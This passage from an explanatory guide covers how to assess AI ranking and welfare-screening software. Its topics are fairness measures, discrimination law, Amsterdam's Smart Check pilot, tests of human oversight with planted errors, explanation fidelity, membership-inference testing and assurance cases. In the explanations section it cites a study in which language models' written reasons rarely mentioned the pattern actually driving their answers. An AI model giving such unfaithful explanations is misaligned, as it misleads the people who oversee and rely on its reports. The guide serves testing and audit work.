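Now suppose that 50% of group A and 30% of group B are suitable for a job at the invented chain, and that the software has a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both. The false-positive rate has to be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 3/7 × 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 0.086 for group B. In numbers of people:

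| Out of 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 500 | 300 |
| Suitable and recommended | 400 | 240 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 100 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 60 / 700 ≈ 8.6% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get a recommendation as one from group B. The selection-rate ratio is also low, at 300 / 500 = 0.6. The supplier could raise the false-positive rate for group B to 20% by recommending 140 unsuitable applicants instead of 60, but only 240 (63%) of the 380 people recommended from that group would be suitable. Recruiters might notice and start to discount recommendations for group B.

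Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: a score means the same probability in each group, suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and so do unsuitable people. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and all three can approximately hold only if one of those two cases approximately holds. The proof also applies to human decisions, so the chain could not avoid the conflict by going back to recruiters.

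An assessor should first question the base rates. The 30% figure for group B depends on the managers' judgement. If they undervalue that group's experience, part of the conflict comes from their judgement rather than from any difference between the applicants.

If the assessor confirms the difference, they should ask whom each kind of mistake harms. In hiring, a suitable applicant whom the software misses may not get a job, while recommending an unsuitable one mostly wastes the recruiter's time. An equal miss rate is therefore a reasonable main criterion for the chain, and the software in this example meets it. In a fraud check, the false-positive rate matters more because a false positive means officials investigate an innocent person.

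The assessor should report the other measures alongside the main one, so that anyone who disagrees with the chain's choice can see its drawbacks. The criterion should also set a maximum miss rate for every group. Otherwise, the supplier could make the rates equal by missing more suitable people in the group that had been doing better.

### Why a good ratio does not make software lawful

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and one victim is enough to establish it. If the invented software took 10 points off for pregnancy, the chain would break the law even if its selection-rate ratio for women were 1.

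In indirect discrimination, the neutral rule that causes the disadvantage is justified only if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary for achieving it. Suppose the software favours people with a forklift licence, which more men than women hold. The chain could probably justify this for a job driving forklifts, but not for a job at the tills, although the ratio might be the same for both. To judge whether a rule is justified, the assessor needs to know which input causes the gap, whether the job requires it and whether a less harmful alternative would work as well.

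EU law sets no general ratio at which discrimination begins. Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, if an applicant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. A chain that had kept its test results and its reasons would be better able to do so.

Correcting a bad ratio can itself create a legal problem. If the supplier added points for women, the score would depend on gender. The law allows positive action only within limits, and in 1995 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in fields where women were under-represented. Removing an input that the job doesn't require is usually safer.

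Suppliers often cite the US four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treated a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The same ratio is the main figure in the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software. A ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold, but the rule was only a rule of thumb, and the simple calculation doesn't take into account whether 200 or 2,000 people applied. The larger invented test shows that women are at a disadvantage, but not that the true ratio is below four-fifths, because the interval from 0.62 to 0.91 includes 0.8.

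According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the four-fifths rule, but employers remain liable for disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commission voted the same day to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex, which will leave less data for finding such disparities.

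How much employers will have to justify is also uncertain. In *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Knappenberger (2026) summarises the traditional test. The worker must show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that an employer should only need to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A disparate impact case is also on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

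### When data on protected traits are missing

An employer can often supply applicants' gender and age for comparing groups, since these are ordinary personal data. The law protects data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation more strictly, and the AI Act permits using them to counter bias only under narrow conditions. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union replaced the Act's earlier rule with Article 4a, which now sets out these conditions.

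Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias as well as this permission. Deployers have only the permission, at least under this article, so the invented chain could lawfully decide not to use it. Providers can use the permission to prepare before the high-risk requirements apply in December 2027.

Because Article 4a allows sensitive data only where other data would not work, the tester should start with the least intrusive method, artificial CVs with different names, which involves no real applicants. If this doesn't show whether the software treats applicants unfairly, the chain can give applicants a voluntary questionnaire and store the answers under a code, away from the recruiters. People who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer, so the tester should check whether applicants who answered are recommended more often than those who didn't.

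Guessing ethnic origin from names or addresses tends to make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose the software recommends 20% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size, a ratio of 0.5. If the guess is wrong for a fifth of each group, and those mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the measured rates are 18% and 12%, a ratio of 0.67. The guesses can also count as sensitive data, in which case the legal conditions on such data still apply.

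The chain could not send applicants' answers to the supplier, because nobody may pass the sensitive data on. But it could run the supplier's test program itself and return only totals for each group, leaving out groups so small that the totals would identify someone.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the investigative newsroom designed tests for the city's model. The city ran them on applicants' records and sent back totals for eight ways of dividing the applicants, such as by gender or citizenship. The work was slow and required some trust in the city. The city could not recreate its own division of the data into training and test sets, and some results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. An auditor could rely less on trust by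 watching the tests run and adding invented records with known results.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The model was Smart Check, which Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

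Caseworkers had been choosing which applications to investigate. An investigator can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of the investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

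The city took many precautions. It chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, also lists assessments of data protection and human rights, and training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. An employee would check each flagged application before a full investigation.

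Comments from the Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for the project to stop. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn the caseworkers' prejudices. The city then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

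| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% | Dutch |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. On this measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

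The chosen measure can miss unequal treatment of applicants who needed no investigation. Based on the figures, these were about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have passed. But a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

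To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for the other applications. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the model's bias against full-time parents grew.

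The proofs rule out perfect equality on all the measures when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved an investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

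Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

Chance may explain part of the difference. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 women and 82 of 800 men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but z would be only about 1.4. With twice as many mistakes among the same 800 women and 800 men, z would be about 2.1. The accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications.

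In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought that no correction could fix a system that judges people by what others did in the past. He had warned that equal results for migrants overall could still hide discrimination against migrant women, and he suggested building software to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, objected that officials had treated political questions, such as when profiling is justified, as boxes to tick.

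Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the model meant returning to caseworkers who were biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff. This is a good reason to test the caseworkers, but it does not justify using a model that had failed to meet the aims set for it.

Welfare recipients may not accept such a model even if it passes. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. Amsterdam's public entry for Smart Check gives them little reason to trust it more. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still presents the model as fairer and more accurate than the existing process, and it doesn't mention the pilot's results. The city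 has also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

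## Checking human oversight, explanations and data protection

A score on test data can show how often the invented ranking software is right, but not whether a recruiter would notice a mistake, whether a rejected applicant could find out what went wrong, or whether someone could work out from the model whose applications the supplier used to train it. Companies often answer these questions with a document, such as an oversight policy or a privacy assessment, but this is weak evidence because it only describes what should happen. To get strong evidence, a tester has to create a situation where a safeguard is needed and see whether it works.

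### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong,
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output,
- interpret the output correctly,
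- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all, and
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The invented supplier therefore has to build a button that moves an applicant up the list, and the supermarket chain has to employ recruiters who know when to press it and are allowed to do so.

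An assessor who finds the button, a training certificate and a written policy has shown only that oversight is possible. Published methods rarely require more. The seven activities that Buscemi and colleagues list for checking human agency and oversight are all controls rather than tests. Poretschkin and colleagues ask for a documented process for supervising the application, including how users can recognise errors, but not for a test of whether users do recognise them.

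Logs are somewhat better evidence. If recruiters spend an average of eight seconds on an application, they are probably not judging it. But the share of recommendations they override is hard to interpret, because a rate of 1% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

### Planting known errors

A tester can check human oversight by planting errors. Suppose experienced managers have agreed which of 200 past applicants to the invented chain were suitable. The tester keeps 160 correct scores and replaces the other 40 with wrong ones. Recruiters then work through the applications at their normal pace, without knowing which scores are wrong.

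| What the recruiters saw | Applications | Scores they overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicant with a wrongly low score | 20 | 5 |
| Unsuitable applicant with a wrongly high score | 20 | 17 |
| Applicant with a correct score | 160 | 16 |

The recruiters caught 22 of the 40 errors, or 55%. With so few errors, the true rate could be from about 40% to 70%. The main problem is that recruiters caught 85% of the errors at the top of the list but only 25% of those further down, where a mistake can keep a suitable applicant from getting the job.

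The last row matters too, because recruiters can also override correct scores. Suppose the software is wrong about 40 of 1,000 applicants, and recruiters behave as they did in the test. They correct 22 of the 40 errors but also override 96 of the 960 correct scores, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 40 to 114. At these rates, oversight reduces wrong decisions only if the software is wrong more than about 15% of the time. But some mistakes do more harm than others, so the criterion should set separate limits for missed errors of each kind and for wrong overrides.

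The recruiters probably did better in this test than they would in normal work, because one score in five was wrong and people who keep finding errors tend to look harder. Spreading the errors over several weeks is more realistic but takes longer. With one error in every 50 applications, the recruiters would have to read 2,000 applications to see 40 errors. The chain should tell the recruiters and the works council that such tests take place, but not when, and must make sure that no planted error harms a real applicant.

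A second group of recruiters should judge the same applications without scores. Suppose 20 suitable applicants received low scores. If the second group recognises 16 of them as suitable, and the first group, which saw the scores, recognised only five, the scores are misleading recruiters.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar comparison by researchers at the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and names and affiliations signalled their race. The participants' choices came to mirror the bias in the recommendations.

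### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals can prevent discrimination by an AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan's proceeds to pay back to the lender.

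The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic version that relying on its recommendations might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did better.

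| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: sums solved by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the recommended applicant | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: amount repaid by the chosen applicant | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: amount repaid by the recommended applicant | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The professionals would have done better by always following the AI. But even when it rated one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one.

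Even this weak influence affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women, and with the fair version this preference disappeared. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that with the generic version the preference turned into discrimination against women, but the detailed results in the full report describe this reversal only for male professionals. Both say that the generic version led the professionals to choose fewer Italians. The fair version did not stop German professionals from favouring Germans.

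EU Policy Lab (2025), the team's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, and even an explicit warning did not solve the problem. But it is weaker evidence of how well a good recruiter could oversee good software. Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, so they lacked the expertise in the task to correct the model. A supermarket recruiter, by contrast, may know things about warehouse work that aren't in the data. The "fair" model was also fair only in that it ignored two inputs, and income can partly stand in for gender.

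Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation between how much the professionals said they had relied on the AI and how often they had followed it. A survey in which recruiters say they check every recommendation is therefore weak evidence that they do.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals. These interviewees tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The invented chain could write such guidance and then repeat the planted-error test to see whether the guidance helps.

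### Do oversight rules protect faulty systems?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and objects that they rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. People accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones, and explanations do not reliably help them tell the difference.

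Green thinks ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because the rule requiring it makes a faulty system look acceptable. A public agency can adopt software with known flaws on the grounds that an official has the final say. When the software harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. He would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. Both would go through public review before the agency adopts the software.

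People sometimes do catch a model's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault once produced wrong scores, and in 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. The staff could draw on the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped. Oversight may therefore work better when people have information that the model lacks.

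Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, also connects it with accountability and empathy. A rejected applicant may want to talk to someone who can answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Defenders of the AI Act can add that Article 14 applies in addition to the Act's requirements for accuracy and data quality, so a provider can't use a human reviewer to excuse a bad model.

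These replies do not justify a rule that only requires someone to be present. If the hypothetical chain has never tested its recruiters, it should not count their oversight as reducing risk. A test with planted errors would provide some of the evidence Green asks for, but it would not settle whether the chain should use software to rank people at all.

### Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

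Suppose the example software shows a recruiter that an applicant lost 12 points for having no forklift licence. This explanation is faithful if the missing licence lowered the score by about that much. It can be clear and plausible without being faithful, because the program that produces it is often separate from the one that calculates the score.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment used a common method called LIME. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one application, records the model's output for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show which inputs seem to matter, but they describe an approximation of the model for applications similar to that one, and the approximation can be poor.

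To check this, a tester could take 200 applications, remove the factor that the explanation ranks first, and measure how much the score changes. The tester then repeats this with a factor chosen at random. If the scores change by an average of 12 points in the first case and 3 in the second, the explanations identify factors that affect the score. If both averages are about 5, the explanations are no better than guessing. The result needs careful interpretation, because removing a fact can leave an unusual gap in the CV, which may itself change the score.

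Poretschkin and colleagues require tests of an explanation's fidelity and want them to cover wrong outputs in particular. A recruiter needs the explanation most when the software is wrong. If the model gave an applicant a lower score because it misread a date, the explanation should point to the date, not to a reason that sounds more acceptable.

Planting a known cause in the model gives even clearer evidence. The supplier can build a copy that secretly takes off 15 points for one postcode, and the tester can check whether the explanations mention the postcode. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports a similar test, in which language models received example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasons hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, so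 a supplier that uses a language model to write explanations should repeat the test with its current one.

### Whether the reader understands it

An explanation can be faithful but still unclear to its reader. For example, Poretschkin and colleagues note that a chart showing which blood values led to a diagnosis may help a doctor but not the patient. They suggest testing explanations in a study with people whose qualifications match those of the expected readers. One possible criterion they give is that many participants confirm that the explanation is clear.

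Asking users whether an explanation is clear is better than asking the developers, but users can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand it. A stronger test is to have them predict how the system will behave. The tester shows recruiters a job application with its score and explanation, changes one fact in the application and asks whether the score will rise, fall or stay the same. Other recruiters do the same task without the explanation. If 70% of the answers are right with the explanation and 68% without it, the explanation has barely helped recruiters predict the score, even if they liked it.

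The tester should also run the planted-error test with and without explanations, because an explanation can make a wrong score more convincing. If recruiters catch fewer errors when they see explanations, the chain would be better off removing them from the recruiters' screen.

### Whether it helps someone contest a decision

A rejected applicant needs to know whether the software used wrong information about her, whether the reasons for the decision were acceptable and what she can do about it. She may not know that software was involved, a problem that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns about for automated decisions in general.

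The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

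The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must give it concisely and in plain language, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data about them would have changed the result could be enough. If the company's information did not match the assessment it actually carried out, it would have to explain the difference, so the law requires explanations in such cases to be faithful.

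The company had also relied on trade secrets. The court ruled that a company that considers information secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An assessor should therefore not accept "our method is confidential" as a reason for having no explanation ready.

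The right applies to automated decisions. After the SCHUFA ruling, the hypothetical chain would find it hard to argue that its recruiters make the decisions if the planted-error test showed that they almost never depart from the ranking. When people do make the decision, Article 86 of the AI Act can still entitle someone to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in it.

The invented supplier could follow the court's suggestion by telling an applicant, "With two more years of warehouse experience, your score would have been 71 instead of 58." A tester can check this by adding the two years and running the software again. But several changes may have raised the score, and the supplier can choose which one to mention. If closing a three-year career break would also have added 13 points, the applicant has much more reason to complain about the effect of the break than about the effect of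 experience. The tester should therefore search for all the small changes that would have made a real difference and compare them with what the supplier tells applicants.

A complaints procedure also needs testing. Suppose 30 volunteers each receive a rejection based on a CV from which the software has dropped a job. Using the explanation they are given, 24 notice the missing job, 18 manage to send a complaint and five get a corrected ranking. The explanation works fairly well, but the chain handles complaints poorly. Without such a test, the chain might have cited a lack of complaints as evidence that applicants were satisfied.

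### What a data protection impact assessment can show

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. The organisation that decides how to use the data must describe what it will do with them and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures against those risks. It must consult its data protection officer if it has one and, where appropriate, ask the people concerned or their representatives for their views. If the risk would remain high, it must consult the data protection authority before it uses the data.

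The assessment is a good source of claims to test, since they may not be true. Suppose the invented chain states that it deletes rejected applications after six months. A tester can submit an application from a fictitious person with an unusual name, wait until the period is over and search for the name in the recruitment system, the supplier's copies and the data for the next round of training.

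The need for personal data can also be tested. If the chain claims that it needs applicants' home addresses to predict suitability, the supplier can retrain the model without them. If the new model ranks people just as well, the addresses are not necessary. If it ranks them less well, using the addresses could still be disproportionate or discriminatory.

Buscemi and colleagues list nine activities for privacy and data governance. Only one is a test, which checks whether the organisation encrypts data in storage and transmission. Encryption protects the data from theft, but it doesn't limit what the trained model might reveal.

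### Whether the model reveals its training data

A model usually fits its training examples slightly better than new ones, so an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This is called membership inference. A successful attack on the invented software could reveal that someone had applied to the supermarket, which she may not want her current employer to know. An attack on a model trained on a clinic's patient records could reveal that someone has an illness.

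To test the ranking model, the tester needs 1,000 applications from the training data and 1,000 similar ones that the supplier left out of it. For each application, the tester compares the software's score with the chain's actual hiring decision. If the two match unusually closely, the tester guesses that the application was in the training data. In a stronger attack, the tester trains several imitation models, some with a given application and some without it, to learn what difference that application makes.

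Both sets should come from the same period. If all the training applications were from 2024 and all the others from 2025, an attack could seem to succeed merely because applications differ between the two years.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to report the result. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 people whose records are in the training data and 1,000 whose records are not. If it identifies 20 of the first group with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, it will be right about 1,010 times out of 2,000. That is 50.5%, which looks like chance even though 20 people have lost their privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) that testers report how many people in the training data an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few others. People with unusual records are often the easiest to identify,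 so the tester should test them separately.

If the attack finds nobody, the tester has shown only that this attack failed against this version of the model on these records. Someone with a better method or more access might still succeed, and the supplier has to repeat the test after each yearly retraining. A negative result doesn't cover the language model that reads the CVs, which the supplier can't properly test for membership without a list of its training data. The result also doesn't show that the chain had a legal basis for using the applications.

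A tester can also check whether a language model repeats text from its fine-tuning data. The developer plants a few invented records in that data, and the tester then tries to get the model to complete them. If the model supplies an invented person's phone number, it could also supply a real person's.

Differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training, can provide a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. In its simplest form, it limits every membership attack as follows:

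share of members found ≤ e^ε × share of non-members wrongly flagged

The number ε (epsilon) measures how much one person's record can affect the result. With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the same formula gives 298%, so it sets no limit. A supplier that advertises "differentially private" training should therefore state its ε, and the assessor should check that the guarantee covers a person's whole application, not just one line of it.

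## Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict

After testing, an assessor may have dozens of separate findings. Suppose the hypothetical ranking software reads qualifications accurately and leaks little about its training data, but recruiters miss most of the scores that are too low, and one fairness test is inconclusive. The supermarket chain still has to decide whether to use, restrict or reject the software, and should be able to explain its decision to an applicant or a court.

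### From measures to a finding on each area

Once the criteria are set, Poretschkin and colleagues work from the bottom up. The developer lists its measures, which are the steps that reduce a risk or show that it is under control, and sorts them by where they take effect. For the invented software, the list might include these:

| Where it takes effect | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Adding CVs with foreign certificates to the training data | Document explaining where the CVs came from and why they help |
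| AI component | Correcting the model's overconfidence | Test report |
| Embedding in the other software | Sending unreadable files to a recruiter without a score | Test report |
| Operation | Answering complaints within two weeks | Description of the process |

Each kind of evidence has its own requirements. A document must let a competent outsider see why a measure works. A test report must describe the test data and the procedure as well as the results. A process description must set out the steps in detail, even if nobody uses the application yet. The developer doesn't have to take every measure in the catalogue and can add others, as long as the measures together are sufficient.

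The catalogue counts planned processes, so an application can pass before it goes into operation. A buyer needs a verdict by then, but part of it depends on promises. The assessor should list these separately and check later whether staff keep them. The catalogue also accepts documents where a test would be better. For example, most of its measures for keeping a model from revealing business secrets require only documentation.

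The assessor then judges the evidence at three levels. For each risk area, such as robustness, the assessor compares the measures with the criteria and records every gap, including criteria the application only partly meets. For each of the six broader areas, from fairness to data protection, the assessor collects these gaps and classes the residual risks as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. Finally, the assessor compares the six areas with each other.

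### When a gap can be excused

Meeting a criterion is only a sign that a risk is under control, so an application that misses one does not automatically fail. Suppose the invented software misreads 2% of blurred scans when the limit is 1%. If the chain's upload form now rejects blurred scans and asks for a better copy, the remaining risk may be negligible.

Poretschkin and colleagues have strict rules for the final verdict, which apply to every area with a medium or high rating:

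- If any area has an unacceptable residual risk, the application is not trustworthy.
- If all the residual risks are negligible, it is trustworthy.
- If some are non-negligible but none is unacceptable, it can be trustworthy only if the developer plausibly shows that conflicts between areas make these risks unavoidable, and justifies which area it put first.

The label "non-negligible but acceptable" is misleading because such a risk is acceptable only if a conflict excuses it, and a tight budget does not excuse it.

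Several such conflicts can arise in software that assesses creditworthiness. Using less personal data protects customers' privacy but usually makes the predictions less accurate. A model that experts can interpret may also be less accurate than one they can't. Giving staff more ways to intervene can create extra entry points for attackers.

In the invented example, the test of clumsy German was inconclusive because 400 applications were too few. A larger test would cost money but would not increase any other risk, so under the rule the supplier has no excuse for leaving this gap.

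The other gap concerns ethnic origin. In a voluntary questionnaire, 120 applicants say that they belong to an ethnic minority. The software recommends 20 of them (17%) and 200 of 1,000 other applicants (20%). The ratio of these rates is 0.83, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.27, so the software could be seriously unfair to the minority. Forcing everyone to answer would give a more precise figure but would intrude on their privacy. The chain could cite this conflict between precision and privacy if it had already tried less intrusive methods, such as artificial CVs with different names.

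Developers can easily claim a conflict that a better design would remove. If the supplier says that an interpretable model would be less accurate, the assessor should ask for the results of the interpretable model the supplier tried. Taken literally, the rule is also too narrow, because it covers only conflicts between areas. Two measures of fairness can conflict just as unavoidably, and an assessor should treat that conflict the same way.

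Someone then has to accept the remaining risk. Poretschkin and colleagues want each organisation to have an authority that confirms the outcome and takes responsibility for it. The person who signs off may care more about the organisation's reputation than about the people affected, so the record should list separately what those people could lose.

### What an assurance case contains

The catalogue organizes the findings, but a reader also needs to see why together they support the verdict. Engineers show this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated context. If the claim is about safety, they call the argument a safety case.

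*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after a fire at the Windscale site. Offshore oil production followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The regulator sets goals, and each company has to argue that it has met them, since it knows its own technology best. Safety cases now also feature in the safety policies of leading AI developers, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan).

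Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe its main parts:

- The claim at the top is what the authors want to show, and smaller claims below support it.
- The context defines the terms, the system and the setting for which a claim is supposed to hold.
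- The argument explains why the smaller claims, taken together, support the larger one.
- The evidence, such as a test report, supports the claims at the bottom.
- Assumptions are statements that the authors rely on without supporting them in this case.

Authors can also address doubts about any weak point in the case by attaching a separate "confidence argument" to it. For example, a safety case usually depends on a list of hazards, so Habli and colleagues attach an argument about how the team drew up the list and who reviewed it.

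New evidence can always overturn an assurance case, so it isn't a proof. Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

### AMLAS for machine-learning components

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine-learning component while engineers develop it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, and at the end of each the team fills in part of a ready-made argument:

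1. Scoping: decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Requirements: translate these into terms that suit a model.
3. Data: show that the training and test data fit the requirements.
4. Learning: justify how the team built and trained the model.
5. Verification: test the model on data that the developers have not used.
6. Deployment: install the model in the system and test it there.

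For a self-driving car, the first stage might produce the requirement that the component identifies people at a crossing in their correct position from 50 metres away. In the second stage, this becomes a requirement that no box the model draws around a pedestrian is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. If the model fails this requirement in the fifth stage, the team may have to go back and collect more data.

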